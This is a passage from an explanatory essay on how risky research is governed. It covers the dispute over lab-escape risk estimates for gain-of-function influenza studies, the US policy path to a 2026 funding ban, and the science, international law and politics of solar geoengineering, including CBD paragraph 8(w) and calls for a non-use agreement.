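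In late 2011 a federal advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the two papers without the details that someone could misuse. The following March it backed full publication of revised versions, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. In January 2012, between the two decisions, 39 researchers, including the lead authors, agreed to a 60-day moratorium on making H5N1 more contagious in mammals, which they extended and formally ended a year later.

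In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent department of the NIH, set seven conditions for funding such experiments. One was that no safer method could answer the same question. Another was that the new virus could also arise through natural evolution. Epstein considers this the most important condition, because a virus that would never evolve naturally threatens people only if a laboratory makes it and lets it out.

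Accidents at government laboratories reopened the argument in 2014. Staff shipped live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead, found vials of smallpox virus that should have been removed 35 years earlier, and contaminated a sample of mild bird flu virus with H5N1. None of these accidents involved engineered viruses, but they showed that even leading laboratories make basic mistakes. One group of scientists called for researchers to stop creating potential pandemic viruses until someone had measured the risks. A rival group, which included the leaders of both ferret studies, replied that the work was essential and could be done safely.

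On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more contagious or more harmful in mammals. Agency heads could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause was to last until the government had assessed the risks and benefits and adopted a new policy.

### The dispute over the odds

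In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause with a sample calculation. They multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then spreads worldwide.

American records for 2004 to 2010 show four infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels, and 2,044 laboratory-years of work with dangerous agents. Dividing the two gives an infection rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year. The true rate at level 3 must be higher, because the 2,044 years also include laboratories at other levels. In published models, the chance of global spread from one infected worker ranges from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the 0.2% rate by that range gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

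To estimate the death toll, they assumed that the virus would infect 24% to 38% of seven billion people, as past flu pandemics had done, and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. They concluded that the expected toll was 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The lower figure follows from their assumptions, which put the smallest pandemic at about 17 million deaths (0.24 × 7 billion × 0.01), and 0.01% of that is roughly 2,000. They had mistakenly given that pandemic's toll as 2 million, which would make the lower figure 200, and they later corrected the death figures. The range is wide mainly because the assumed fatality rate varies by a factor of 60, and nobody can know the actual rate before such a virus infects people.

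In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (January 2015), Fouchier started from the same accident records and estimated less than one event in 33 billion years. The event he considered was less severe: a worker in his own laboratory becoming infected and passing the virus to anyone else, whether or not a pandemic followed. The table compares his assumptions with the high end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range.

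| Fouchier's assumption | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| Lower starting rate, because none of the recorded infections involved a virus and only ten people have access | 14 times |
| Airtight cabinets, experienced staff and working in pairs | 10 times |
| Vaccination of staff | 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 times |
| Less virus given off by vaccinated and treated workers | 100 times |
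| Quarantine after any exposure | 100 times |
| Weaker spread of a ferret-adapted virus | 2 times |

Multiplied together, the estimated reductions from these steps lower the risk by a factor of about 40 million. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had exact figures for how well each safety measure works, but he considered his estimates conservative.

Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, disputed almost every step of Fouchier's estimate. Fouchier had treated zero virus infections in 2,044 laboratory-years as proof that the rate was below 1 in 2,044. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%, which is only slightly below the 0.2% Lipsitch and Inglesby had used. The bound should be higher because many of those laboratories did not work on viruses. They called Fouchier's tenfold reduction for a better laboratory arbitrary.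 Clinical data suggested to them that drugs and vaccines together make a patient perhaps five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. Fouchier had also counted these protections twice, because many laboratories already vaccinate and treat their staff, and the recorded infection rate partly reflects this.

Multiplying the reductions also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which is the same assumption that troubled reactor engineers. Quarantine and antiviral drugs both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, the two measures together cannot cut the risk by more than a factor of ten, however well each works when staff use it. In the three accidents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had recently reported, staff had taken dangerous material out of the containment laboratory believing it was harmless, so the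 equipment inside could no longer protect anyone.

Fouchier's laboratory was probably safer than the average one in the American records, and his critics agreed that an assessment should take some account of this. But even slight doubt about his argument makes the overall risk far higher than his final figure. If there is a 1% chance that his reasoning is wrong and that the true risk is 0.01% a year, the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, then the overall risk is at least 0.01 × 0.0001 = 10^-6 a year, about 30,000 times his figure.

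### The government's own study

The NIH paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million for an independent assessment, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Gryphon delivered a draft in December 2015 and the final version in April 2016. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, report its estimate as a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in this type of research in the United States would cause a pandemic. They doubled the range to include deliberate misuse, which Gryphon had judged about as serious as accidents, and assumed that a quarter of the research is American, so they multiplied by four to get a worldwide range of 0.016% to 0.8% a year.

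Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, shows how Gryphon's draft reached such figures. Gryphon knew of no infections in about 100 influenza laboratories over 20 years, so it assumed that three had gone unreported. Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is 0.15% per laboratory-year, close to Lipsitch and Inglesby's 0.2%. The estimates differ much more on the chance that an infection causes a pandemic. Gryphon estimated that 2% of infections with seasonal flu would cause a local outbreak and that 20% of those outbreaks would become pandemics. That gives a 0.4% chance per infection, compared with the 5% to 60% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used.

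Klotz thought the local-outbreak step was unnecessary because one infected researcher can start a pandemic directly. He calculated that removing it would make the estimated risk 50 times higher. He was too quick to discard it, because laboratories monitor and isolate their staff, which stops some infections from spreading. But the 2% probability assigned to this step is probably too low for a virus to which nobody is immune. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) simulated the escape of a virus resembling the original strain of COVID-19. Without routine testing, one infected worker started an outbreak of at least 50 cases in 42% of the simulations.

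Klotz also used Gryphon's figures to estimate the risk from bird flu that spreads through the air. He assumed the work would be done in level 3 laboratories as careful as those that handle SARS, where Gryphon put the infection rate at 3% of the rate in seasonal flu laboratories. The chance of a pandemic is then 0.0015 × 0.03 × 0.004 = 1.8 × 10^-7 per laboratory-year.

| Source | Event | Place | Chance per year |
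|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | Pandemic | One laboratory | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Fouchier | Any spread from an infected worker | His own laboratory | Below 1 in 33 billion |
| Gryphon, as reported by Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Pandemic | All such research in the United States | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Klotz, from Gryphon's figures | Pandemic of airborne bird flu | One laboratory | 1 in 5.6 million |

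Klotz's probability is low, but the expected number of deaths is not. If the virus infected a quarter of the world and killed 5% of those infected, about 90 million people would die, which works out to 16 expected deaths per laboratory-year. He pointed out that no ethics board would approve a study on human subjects that it expected to kill 16 people a year.

Fouchier argued that the next pandemic was far more likely to come from nature, which had produced one about every 30 years, a risk of roughly 3% a year. Ten laboratories at Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates would add 0.1% to 1% a year, so the natural risk is larger even on their figures, but not by the "orders of magnitude" Fouchier claimed. As Kent argued about colliders, a larger natural risk does not justify adding to it, though research that reduces the natural risk might be worth some danger.

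### The missing accident data

The government had asked Gryphon for the absolute risk of an accident. Two Gryphon analysts, Ritterson and Casagrande, explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017) that gaps in the data forced them to concentrate on relative risk, meaning how much more dangerous a modified virus would be than the original.

They found that human error dominated. In one scenario, a person was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. Yet they could find only one set of measurements of human error from biological workplaces, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians. For everything else they used error rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. The United States had no comprehensive record of accidents and near misses in high-containment laboratories,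 and nobody knew how many such laboratories were operating.

Relative risk avoids much of this problem because the unknown accident rate cancels out. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) gives the example of altering a seasonal flu strain to evade existing immunity. This makes an outbreak two to three times more likely to escape local control and the resulting pandemic about ten times deadlier, so the risk rises 20 to 30 times. An increase that large justifies extra safeguards, but it does not show whether to allow the experiment, because the absolute risk may still be tiny.

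Casagrande thought much of the public disagreement came from different views of what baseline risk was acceptable. Most modified strains posed less risk than the most dangerous natural one, which Gryphon by then took to be the 1957 pandemic flu. He asked whether it made sense to stop funding research on the modified strains while still funding research on more dangerous natural viruses.

### How far the hazard had a precedent

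Laboratory infections happen often enough for researchers to count them. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study that found 309 infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal, and traced 69% to procedural errors by staff. Small outbreaks have followed some accidents. Cohen and colleagues list a smallpox outbreak linked to a University of Birmingham laboratory in the late 1970s, and SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004.

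Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) say in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that the H1N1 flu strain that caused illness around the world from 1977 to 2009 probably came from a laboratory accident. Fouchier replied that nobody knows what happened in 1977, when containment was limited and researchers tested live flu strains on people. On either account, the virus was an old strain that researchers had not made more dangerous, though their work may have released it.

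The chance that an infection spreads is harder to estimate from past cases. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that none of the 11 infections in the American records for 2004 to 2010 passed to another person. With so few infections, the 95% upper bound on the chance of spread is about 24%, so the records are compatible with Gryphon's 2% and with much of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. They are also weak evidence about influenza, because none of the 11 infections involved a virus.

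The origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved. If it began with a laboratory accident, research has already caused a pandemic that killed millions, and estimates that treat such an event as hypothetical need revising, though the escaped virus could have been an unaltered one collected from animals. A natural origin would be evidence about natural pandemics and would not make laboratories any safer. No confirmed pandemic has come from a virus that scientists deliberately enhanced. The hazard is therefore only partly unprecedented, since there are records of laboratory infections and a few small outbreaks, but no frequency data for the final step to a pandemic.

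### What the research is worth

Gryphon compared the benefits of gain-of-function studies with what other research could achieve. Casagrande reports that Gryphon found critical benefits in several kinds of influenza study, including those that make the virus more contagious or more virulent, or help it evade immunity or drugs. Gryphon judged benefits by type of study and did not estimate a number of lives saved that a decision-maker could compare with the expected deaths.

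Supporters could point to some practical use. CDC scientists wrote that they had recognized the threat from H7N9, another bird flu, from markers identified in the ferret experiments, and had sent teams to Cambodia because of such markers. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that nobody knew whether the flagged strains were more dangerous than others, so there was no evidence that the markers had improved any decision. The effect of a mutation also depends on the rest of the virus. Lipsitch and Galvani note that the mutations that let H5N1 strains from Indonesia and Vietnam spread between mammals did not enable an Egyptian strain to bind to mammalian receptors.

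Fouchier's defence of his laboratory made it harder to argue for the benefits of its work. In 2011 he called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but in 2015 he thought it unlikely to spread efficiently between people. If ferret results are a poor guide to how the virus spreads in people, the virus is less dangerous, but its mutations are also less useful as a warning. He replied that animal models can still teach researchers the basics of airborne spread, as mouse studies do for immunology. That is a reasonable defence of the work as basic science, but a weaker claim than that researchers could use it to warn of the next pandemic.

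Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted to compare whole research programmes. The money for gain-of-function experiments could instead pay for surveillance, universal flu vaccines, or studies of single proteins and of viruses that cannot multiply. The experiments are worth their risks only if a programme that includes them does better than one that spends the same money on safer work. This is the right comparison, although Lipsitch and Galvani conceded that fully understanding how flu spreads will eventually require work with whole viruses.

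A decade later, Congress's auditor, the GAO, reported in *High Risk Research* (2026) that gain-of-function research had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and cause disease. But experts still did not broadly agree on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

### A scale in place of a pass mark

The NIH also commissioned an ethical analysis from the philosopher Michael Selgelid. The 2013 rules had required an experiment to meet every condition. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, reviewed existing ethical and decision-making frameworks and proposed judging each study on a scale from most to least acceptable, using eight considerations:

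- how important the research question is
- whether the study is likely to answer it, with benefits that outweigh the risks
- whether researchers have reduced the risks and ruled out safer methods
- how manageable the remaining risks are
- whether the risks and benefits fall fairly on different people, with compensation for any harm
- whether the decision reflects the values of the public and its attitude to risk
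- how good the evidence is on all these points
- how far other countries accept the research

Suppose a study could lead to a vaccine against an imminent pandemic, but nobody could guarantee containment of the virus. The study would fail a pass-or-fail rule that requires manageable risks. Selgelid would let its exceptional importance offset some of the danger. His scale also includes factors that a death estimate omits, such as whether people in countries with poor hospitals would bear most of the harm without sharing the benefits.

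A funder eventually has to say yes or no, but Selgelid deliberately drew no sharp line, so two reviewers could agree on where a study stands on all eight considerations and still disagree about funding it. He argues that the public's values should help settle how to weight the considerations, which requires some way of finding out what those values are. The scale is more useful for showing how to improve a proposal than for deciding when to reject one.

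### From case-by-case review to a ban

HHS lifted the funding pause in December 2017 and adopted a new review framework, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts. The framework covered enhanced versions of pathogens that were likely to be highly virulent and to spread uncontrollably among people, and it excluded viruses found in nature. Department-level officials had to review each proposal before the agency could fund it.

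Critics complained that the reviews were not public. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) asked the government to publish the reviews before the experiments began. GAO recommended in 2023 that HHS define its terms better and tell the public more about who carried out the reviews. HHS had not acted on either recommendation by December 2025.

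In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy that combined the rules on pandemic pathogens with those on research that someone could misuse. Epstein points out that it still covered only government-funded work. The policy also dropped the condition he had considered most important in 2013, so an agency could in principle fund the creation of a pandemic virus that would probably never have arisen in nature.

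A year later, in Executive Order 14292 of May 2025, President Trump told the White House science office to write a stricter replacement policy and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The NIH suspended its projects of this kind that June.

The US government published the replacement on 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society:

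1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
2. weakening immunity or making a vaccine less effective
3. making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more contagious or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

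Work that could lead to one of these outcomes needs a recommendation from a single independent review body, whose members must have no conflicts of interest. The body checks that the experiment does not fall under the ban and should normally decide within 90 days. For emergencies and critical national security work, agencies can ask for a review within 30 days.

Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall into either category. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative statements each year. Anyone whose experiment unexpectedly falls into one of the categories must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that violate these rules can lose their current federal funding and be barred from new life sciences funding for up to five years.

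The policy exempts purely computational research, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The policy applies again if someone turns such a design into a real organism. The exemption makes sense for accidents, since a computer file cannot infect anyone, but it does not address the risk that somebody else will use the design. Casagrande had found that publishing new methods carried little extra risk for influenza, where the dangerous methods were already public, but a significant risk for coronaviruses.

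### The arguments over the ban

The ban applies according to what an experiment might create and how much harm the result could do, so an applicant cannot avoid it by promising excellent containment. This is an advantage when experts starting from the same records disagree about escape rates by a factor of millions. In 2015, Klotz had argued for a ban on live airborne bird flu partly because nobody knew how deadly it would be in people. Supporters can also argue that the public bears the risk of a pandemic without having agreed to it, and that safer experiments may provide much of the useful knowledge.

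The ban can also cover valuable work. Five of its seven outcomes match types of study in which Gryphon had found critical benefits for influenza or coronaviruses. For instance, researchers may try to produce a resistant strain of a virus to learn whether it can become resistant to a new drug. Much of this research will still be allowed, because the ban requires serious harm to society and resistance in a weakened strain threatens few people. But the policy sets no numerical limit for "substantial risk" or serious harm, and with five years of funding at stake, cautious institutions may abandon experiments that the review body would have approved.

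Its treatment of benefits is also unclear. The government says at the outset that nobody should do such research "in any circumstance", but says in a footnote that reviewers should weigh possible benefits for medical countermeasures against the harm. Under a strict reading the research is banned, but a generous reading would bring back much of the risk-benefit assessment that the ban was meant to replace.

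Microbiologists who opposed the 2014 pause argued that basic research often produces surprising results, so nobody can accurately assess its benefits in advance. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that safer experiments can produce surprises too. The possibility of unforeseen benefits is therefore a reason to fund science, but not a reason to choose dangerous experiments over safer ones.

Biosafety specialists worry instead that a ban does little to prevent ordinary accidents with natural pathogens. Ritterson and Casagrande wanted a blame-free national system for reporting accidents and near misses, like the one American aviation set up after a 1974 crash that killed 92 people. They also suggested spending $5 million a year on biosafety research. The 2026 policy requires reports of prohibited work but does not create a general accident register. Regular testing of staff could also help. In the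 simulations by Cohen and colleagues, one test a week cut the chance of a large outbreak from 42% to between 20% and 30%, depending on test quality and how quickly infected workers isolated.

The government also acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would require further legislation, and the policy does not apply to foreign laboratories that take no American funds. If the research moved to places with weaker safeguards, global risk could rise, although losing a major funder would probably reduce the total amount of work.

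The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review panels. The 2025 funding suspension stays in force until the agencies issue their guidance and the review system exists, so for now even borderline experiments that the new body might approve cannot get federal money.

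## Solar geoengineering: a moratorium on something not yet deployed

Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification, means deliberately reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the Earth. It is meant to reduce another hazard, global warming, which will continue to grow if governments simply reject solar geoengineering. By contrast, a government that stops funding dangerous virus experiments can expect the danger from those experiments to fall. Nobody has used solar geoengineering on a scale that would change the climate, but governments agreed on a text against it in 2010.

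### How reflecting sunlight would cool the planet

The Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre of its surface and, when the climate is stable, emits an equal amount of heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps roughly 4 extra watts per square metre. Reflecting about 1.7% (4 ÷ 240) of the sunlight the Earth would otherwise absorb would roughly restore the balance.

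The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it would turn into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid that scatter sunlight. Winds would spread the droplets around the world. Most would fall out within a year or two, so the aircraft would have to keep flying for as long as people wanted the cooling. Another method, marine cloud brightening, would spray sea salt into low clouds over the ocean to make them whiter.

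Aerosol injection could start to lower the global average temperature within months, according to Lazard (2026) in *Planetary Power*. Emission cuts work much more slowly. Even ending carbon dioxide emissions would stop further warming without reversing it, because so much of the gas stays in the air for centuries. But the aerosols would not remove carbon dioxide, which also makes the oceans more acidic.

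### What volcanoes show

In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The world was about half a degree Celsius cooler the following year, and the cooling faded as the droplets formed from the gas fell out of the stratosphere. The eruption is a natural analogue for aerosol injection, and it confirmed that the basic mechanism works quickly. It also gave evidence of side effects, since rainfall over land decreased and the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, thinned.

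Volcanoes are a weaker analogue than the cosmic rays in the collider dispute, which had already produced similar collisions in enormous numbers. No eruption in the modern record has kept the planet cool for the decades the oceans take to respond fully, so two years of volcanic haze cannot show the effects of fifty. If aircraft kept adding sulphur, much of it would also collect on existing droplets. Larger droplets fall sooner and reflect less sunlight per tonne, so the cooling would probably be less than estimates based on Pinatubo.

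Even the side effects are hard to measure from a single eruption. An El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that shifts rainfall around the world, was under way at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the drying Pinatubo caused. To estimate the effects of a longer programme, researchers have to rely on climate models.

### The main fears

Changed rainfall is probably the most serious physical concern. Sunlight drives evaporation more directly than greenhouse gases do, so a planet with more carbon dioxide and less sunlight would have less rain on average than one that had never warmed. Lazard reports that the models disagree about how much rainfall would change in some regions, and even about whether it would rise or fall. Better models could remove some of this uncertainty, but some comes from chaotic variation in the climate. Billions of people depend on monsoon rains, so a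 small shift could do great harm.

Ozone loss is better understood. Sulphuric acid droplets provide surfaces on which chlorine changes into forms that destroy ozone. Much of that chlorine came from refrigerants that countries have since banned, so the effect should shrink as the remaining chlorine disappears. Another material might do less damage, but few experiments have tested one in the stratosphere.

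A sudden end to the programme could cause a termination shock. If the droplets were offsetting 1°C of warming when the flights stopped, much of it could return within about ten years, at roughly four times the present rate of warming. Supporters answer that the droplets would last long enough to give governments some months to restart, and that several countries could keep spare aircraft. Spare fleets, like a reactor's backup pumps, work only if no single event can disable them all. A world war could ground every fleet and leave countries less able to cope with rapid warming.

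People worry about who would control solar geoengineering because the flights might cost only a few billion dollars a year, which many governments could afford. A researcher featured in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) found that rogue actors were unlikely to take control of the global temperature. That finding is more reassuring about a lone billionaire than about a large state that ignores its neighbours' objections. A country that suffered a drought would have reason to blame whoever was running the programme, and the accusation could start a conflict even if it was mistaken. Scientists might be unable to say whether the programme had caused the drought.

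### Paragraph 8(w)

Nearly every country except the United States has joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty to protect nature. In October 2010 its members adopted decision X/33, which contains a paragraph on geoengineering, 8(w). The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* reproduces the text. Governments should ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place while there are no effective global controls on it, until two conditions are met:

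- there is "an adequate scientific basis on which to justify such activities"
- there has been appropriate consideration of the risks to the environment and biodiversity, and of the social, economic and cultural effects

The paragraph exempts small scientific studies in a "controlled setting" if researchers need them to gather specific data, thoroughly assess the possible environmental effects beforehand, and comply with Article 3 of the treaty. That article makes each state responsible for preventing damage beyond its borders.

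A footnote provisionally defines geoengineering as any technology that deliberately reduces sunlight, or takes up carbon from the atmosphere, on a large scale that may affect biodiversity. Read literally, the definition could include planting a very large forest.

The text sets no maximum size for a small study, does not make clear whether a controlled setting can be outdoors, and does not appoint anyone to decide when the scientific basis has become adequate. After Asilomar, biologists could resume work by meeting containment rules that a funding agency had written, but geoengineers have no equivalent rules.

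The studies the paragraph allows may also be unable to meet the scientific condition. A small experiment can show how particles form or react with ozone, but not how the monsoon would respond to decades of dimming. As with mirror life, the decisive test would be close to the activity people fear. Governments could accept models and volcano data as adequate, but they would have to agree on how much uncertainty to tolerate.

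### Is it a moratorium?

Campaigners call paragraph 8(w) a moratorium, but many lawyers dispute the term. Those who accept it point to the instruction to ensure that "no climate-related geo-engineering activities" take place until conditions are met, which is a moratorium in ordinary language. The members adopted the paragraph by consensus and have repeatedly reaffirmed it.

Lawyers who reject the term "moratorium" point first to the opening of paragraph 8, which only "invites" governments "to consider the guidance below" according to their national circumstances. The treaty does not give its conferences a general power to create binding obligations, and governments face no penalty for ignoring the guidance. On this reading, governments have made a serious political statement but not banned anything. The opening words make this the better reading of the law. But a moratorium can be voluntary,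 as the one on recombinant DNA was, so campaigners can reasonably use the word as long as they don't suggest that the moratorium is legally binding.

Countries have done little to carry it out. The treaty's secretariat asked them in 2013 and 2015 what measures they had taken, and very few reported any. The members acknowledged this in a 2016 decision, reproduced in InforMEA's *climate related geoengineering*. They also concluded that existing international rules, such as those on environmental impact assessments, were an incomplete basis for regulating geoengineering worldwide.

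In 2024 they reaffirmed the 2010 text and urged governments to implement it, which the campaign organisation ETC Group (2024) considers a step beyond the original. According to Third World Network, Pacific island states had pushed for this. These states have among the most to lose from rising seas, so their support is evidence against the idea that only countries safe from warming would oppose geoengineering.

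The 2026 conference in Yerevan, Armenia, does not seem to have lifted the restriction. Its negotiations covered biodiversity and climate change, among other subjects, and Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports agreement on all the major texts. Eight days after the conference ended on 31 October, the HOME Alliance (2026), a coalition that opposes geoengineering, was still asking governments to uphold what it called the "long-standing and repeatedly reaffirmed de facto moratorium".

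### Attempts to agree on more

The closest thing to a binding international rule is the 2013 marine geoengineering amendment to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping waste in the ocean. It would prohibit ocean fertilisation, in which people add nutrients such as iron so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide, except for legitimate scientific research that has a permit. Members could later extend it to other marine techniques. The amendment takes effect only after two-thirds of the members accept it, and by 2025 only a handful had done so. It would not cover aircraft releasing sulphur in the stratosphere.

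Switzerland twice asked the UN Environment Assembly, which includes all UN members, to look into geoengineering. In 2019 it proposed an assessment of geoengineering and how to govern it, but withdrew the proposal after the United States and Saudi Arabia objected. In 2024 it proposed an expert group on solar radiation modification, and this time much of the resistance came from countries that feared such a group would make the technology seem legitimate. The African countries at the meeting strongly opposed solar geoengineering, with support from Colombia, Fiji, Mexico, Pakistan and Vanuatu, and the assembly again adopted nothing on the subject.

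Africa's environment ministers called for a global non-use mechanism in 2023. The International Non-Use Agreement campaign's *African Ministers Call for a Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering* reports that in July 2025 they called for a non-use agreement and asked African governments to promote it in other negotiations. The campaign counts nearly sixty countries in the Global South that have spoken out in favour of such an agreement or something similar. None has yet negotiated a treaty.

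A May 2026 working paper from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that solar geoengineering was not "a viable climate response" but still recommended more research, including field experiments. Janos Pasztor, who formerly led an initiative on governing climate interventions, objected that nobody promotes the technique as a solution, only as a possible supplement to emission cuts. A later UNEP report on how to limit warming above 1.5°C did not discuss the technique.

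### What happened to experiments and companies

The best-known planned experiment, Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), never released any particles. Researchers designed it to release up to two kilograms of material such as calcium carbonate from a balloon and measure how the material behaved. That is about a ten-billionth of the mass of sulphur dioxide that Pinatubo released, so any direct effect on the climate would have been far too small to detect.

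In 2021 the team planned a test flight in northern Sweden to check the equipment without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected, as did environmental groups. An advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had consulted the public in Sweden, and in 2024 Harvard ended the project. The opponents were concerned about where such work would lead and who had agreed to it. An assessment of the physical risk of releasing two kilograms of chalk-like dust could not have addressed those concerns.

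Also in 2024, the city council of Alameda, California, voted to stop University of Washington researchers from spraying sea salt from the deck of an old aircraft carrier, even though the city's consultants had found no significant health risk. The researchers had started without much public notice.

In 2025, by contrast, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, announced about £57 million for work on cooling the climate. Five of the first 21 projects planned outdoor experiments. One would use a balloon to hold samples of mineral dust in the stratosphere, then bring them back without releasing any. ARIA required environmental assessments and consultation with local people before any outdoor work. These conditions fit the exemption in paragraph 8(w) if an outdoor site can count as a controlled setting.

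Private companies have been harder to restrain. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 and sold "cooling credits". Mexico announced a ban on solar geoengineering experiments soon afterwards, and the company moved its launches to the United States. Stardust Solutions, a larger American-Israeli company, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own reflective particle. In April 2026 it published a voluntary code of conduct it wrote itself, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)* (2026).

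Several American states have banned solar geoengineering, including Tennessee in 2024 and Florida and Louisiana in 2025. Some supporters of these laws believe that the trails behind aircraft are secret chemical sprays. Some of the laws also prohibit ordinary weather modification, such as seeding clouds to make rain. A state can stop a launch from its own territory, but particles released elsewhere would still drift over it.

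Small university experiments have been restrained the most so far, although they are what paragraph 8(w) comes closest to allowing. The researchers announced their plans or depended on a public institution, so opponents had somewhere to object. A privately funded company is less exposed to that pressure, and the 2010 text applies to it only if a government writes it into law.

The field is nevertheless becoming more open. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 people met in Reykjavik in October 2026 for a summit on deliberate intervention in the climate. Participants were deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Joshua Elliott, whose organisation arranged the meeting, said the existing strategy for a safe climate had failed.

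### Does precaution forbid it?

More than 600 academics support an international non-use agreement. It would commit governments to five measures:

1. no public funding for developing the technology
2. no outdoor experiments
3. no patents
4. no deployment, even of technology that others develop
5. no support for making it a policy option in international bodies

*Precaution Means Non-Use*, the International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering campaign's reply to UNEP, gives the campaign's legal reasoning. The campaigners see precaution as a limit on activities that might do serious or irreversible harm. A decision-maker first assesses the scientific evidence, then weighs the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If the risk remains unacceptable, precaution justifies a ban without full scientific proof.

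They add that developers should have to show that the technology is safe and governable, rather than the people exposed to it having to show that it is not. They cite a 2025 advisory opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights reversed the burden of proof in this way for environmental matters. The opinion supports the general approach but was not a ruling on solar geoengineering, and the court's authority is regional.

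The campaigners' main argument is political, so more precise measurements of droplets would not resolve it. UNEP conceded that the models assume "globally coordinated governance, stable deployment over time and well-controlled interventions". No international body now has the authority to set the Earth's temperature, and the campaigners doubt that a fair one is possible. Consulting vulnerable countries would not satisfy them, because consultation would not give those countries the power to refuse.

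Supporters of research point to the danger of warming itself. According to SRM360's *UNEP Avoids SRM in Report on "Inevitable" Overshoot of 1.5°C*, UNEP expects warming of at least 1.8°C even if every country keeps its promises on emissions. Even an optimistic expansion of carbon removal would probably lower temperatures by no more than a few tenths of a degree this century. If heat waves or crop failures became severe, a government might use solar geoengineering anyway. Research beforehand could show which method would do the least harm, or give that government good reasons not to try.

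The campaigners object that this sets one speculative risk against another, and that the danger of warming is a reason to cut emissions. But their own procedure requires weighing the harms of not acting, which include any deaths that solar geoengineering could have prevented. Faster emission cuts would be better than either risk, but they are not certain to happen. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues more generally that precaution can count against both action and inaction.

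An ungovernable programme could still be worse than the warming, so this does not defeat the case against deployment, but it does weaken the case for stopping outdoor research. If developers must prove that the technology is safe, a ban on all outdoor experiments removes one way for them to do so. The campaigners can answer, correctly, that no evidence about particles would prove that the world can govern their use. The remaining disagreement is about whether physical or political risks should decide the matter.

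### Comparing the risks in deaths

In *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality* (2024), Anthony Harding, David Keith and colleagues compared some of these risks numerically. They used two climate models to estimate how temperatures around the world would change if solar geoengineering cooled the planet by 1°C from 2.5°C of warming. They then estimated how many deaths the cooling would prevent, using statistical relationships between temperature and death rates in past records.

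The central estimate was about 400,000 fewer deaths a year. Hot, mostly poorer regions gained most, while some cold regions had more deaths because their winters became colder. The lives saved were about 13 times the deaths that the programme would cause directly through air pollution and ozone loss, which implies some 30,000 such deaths a year.

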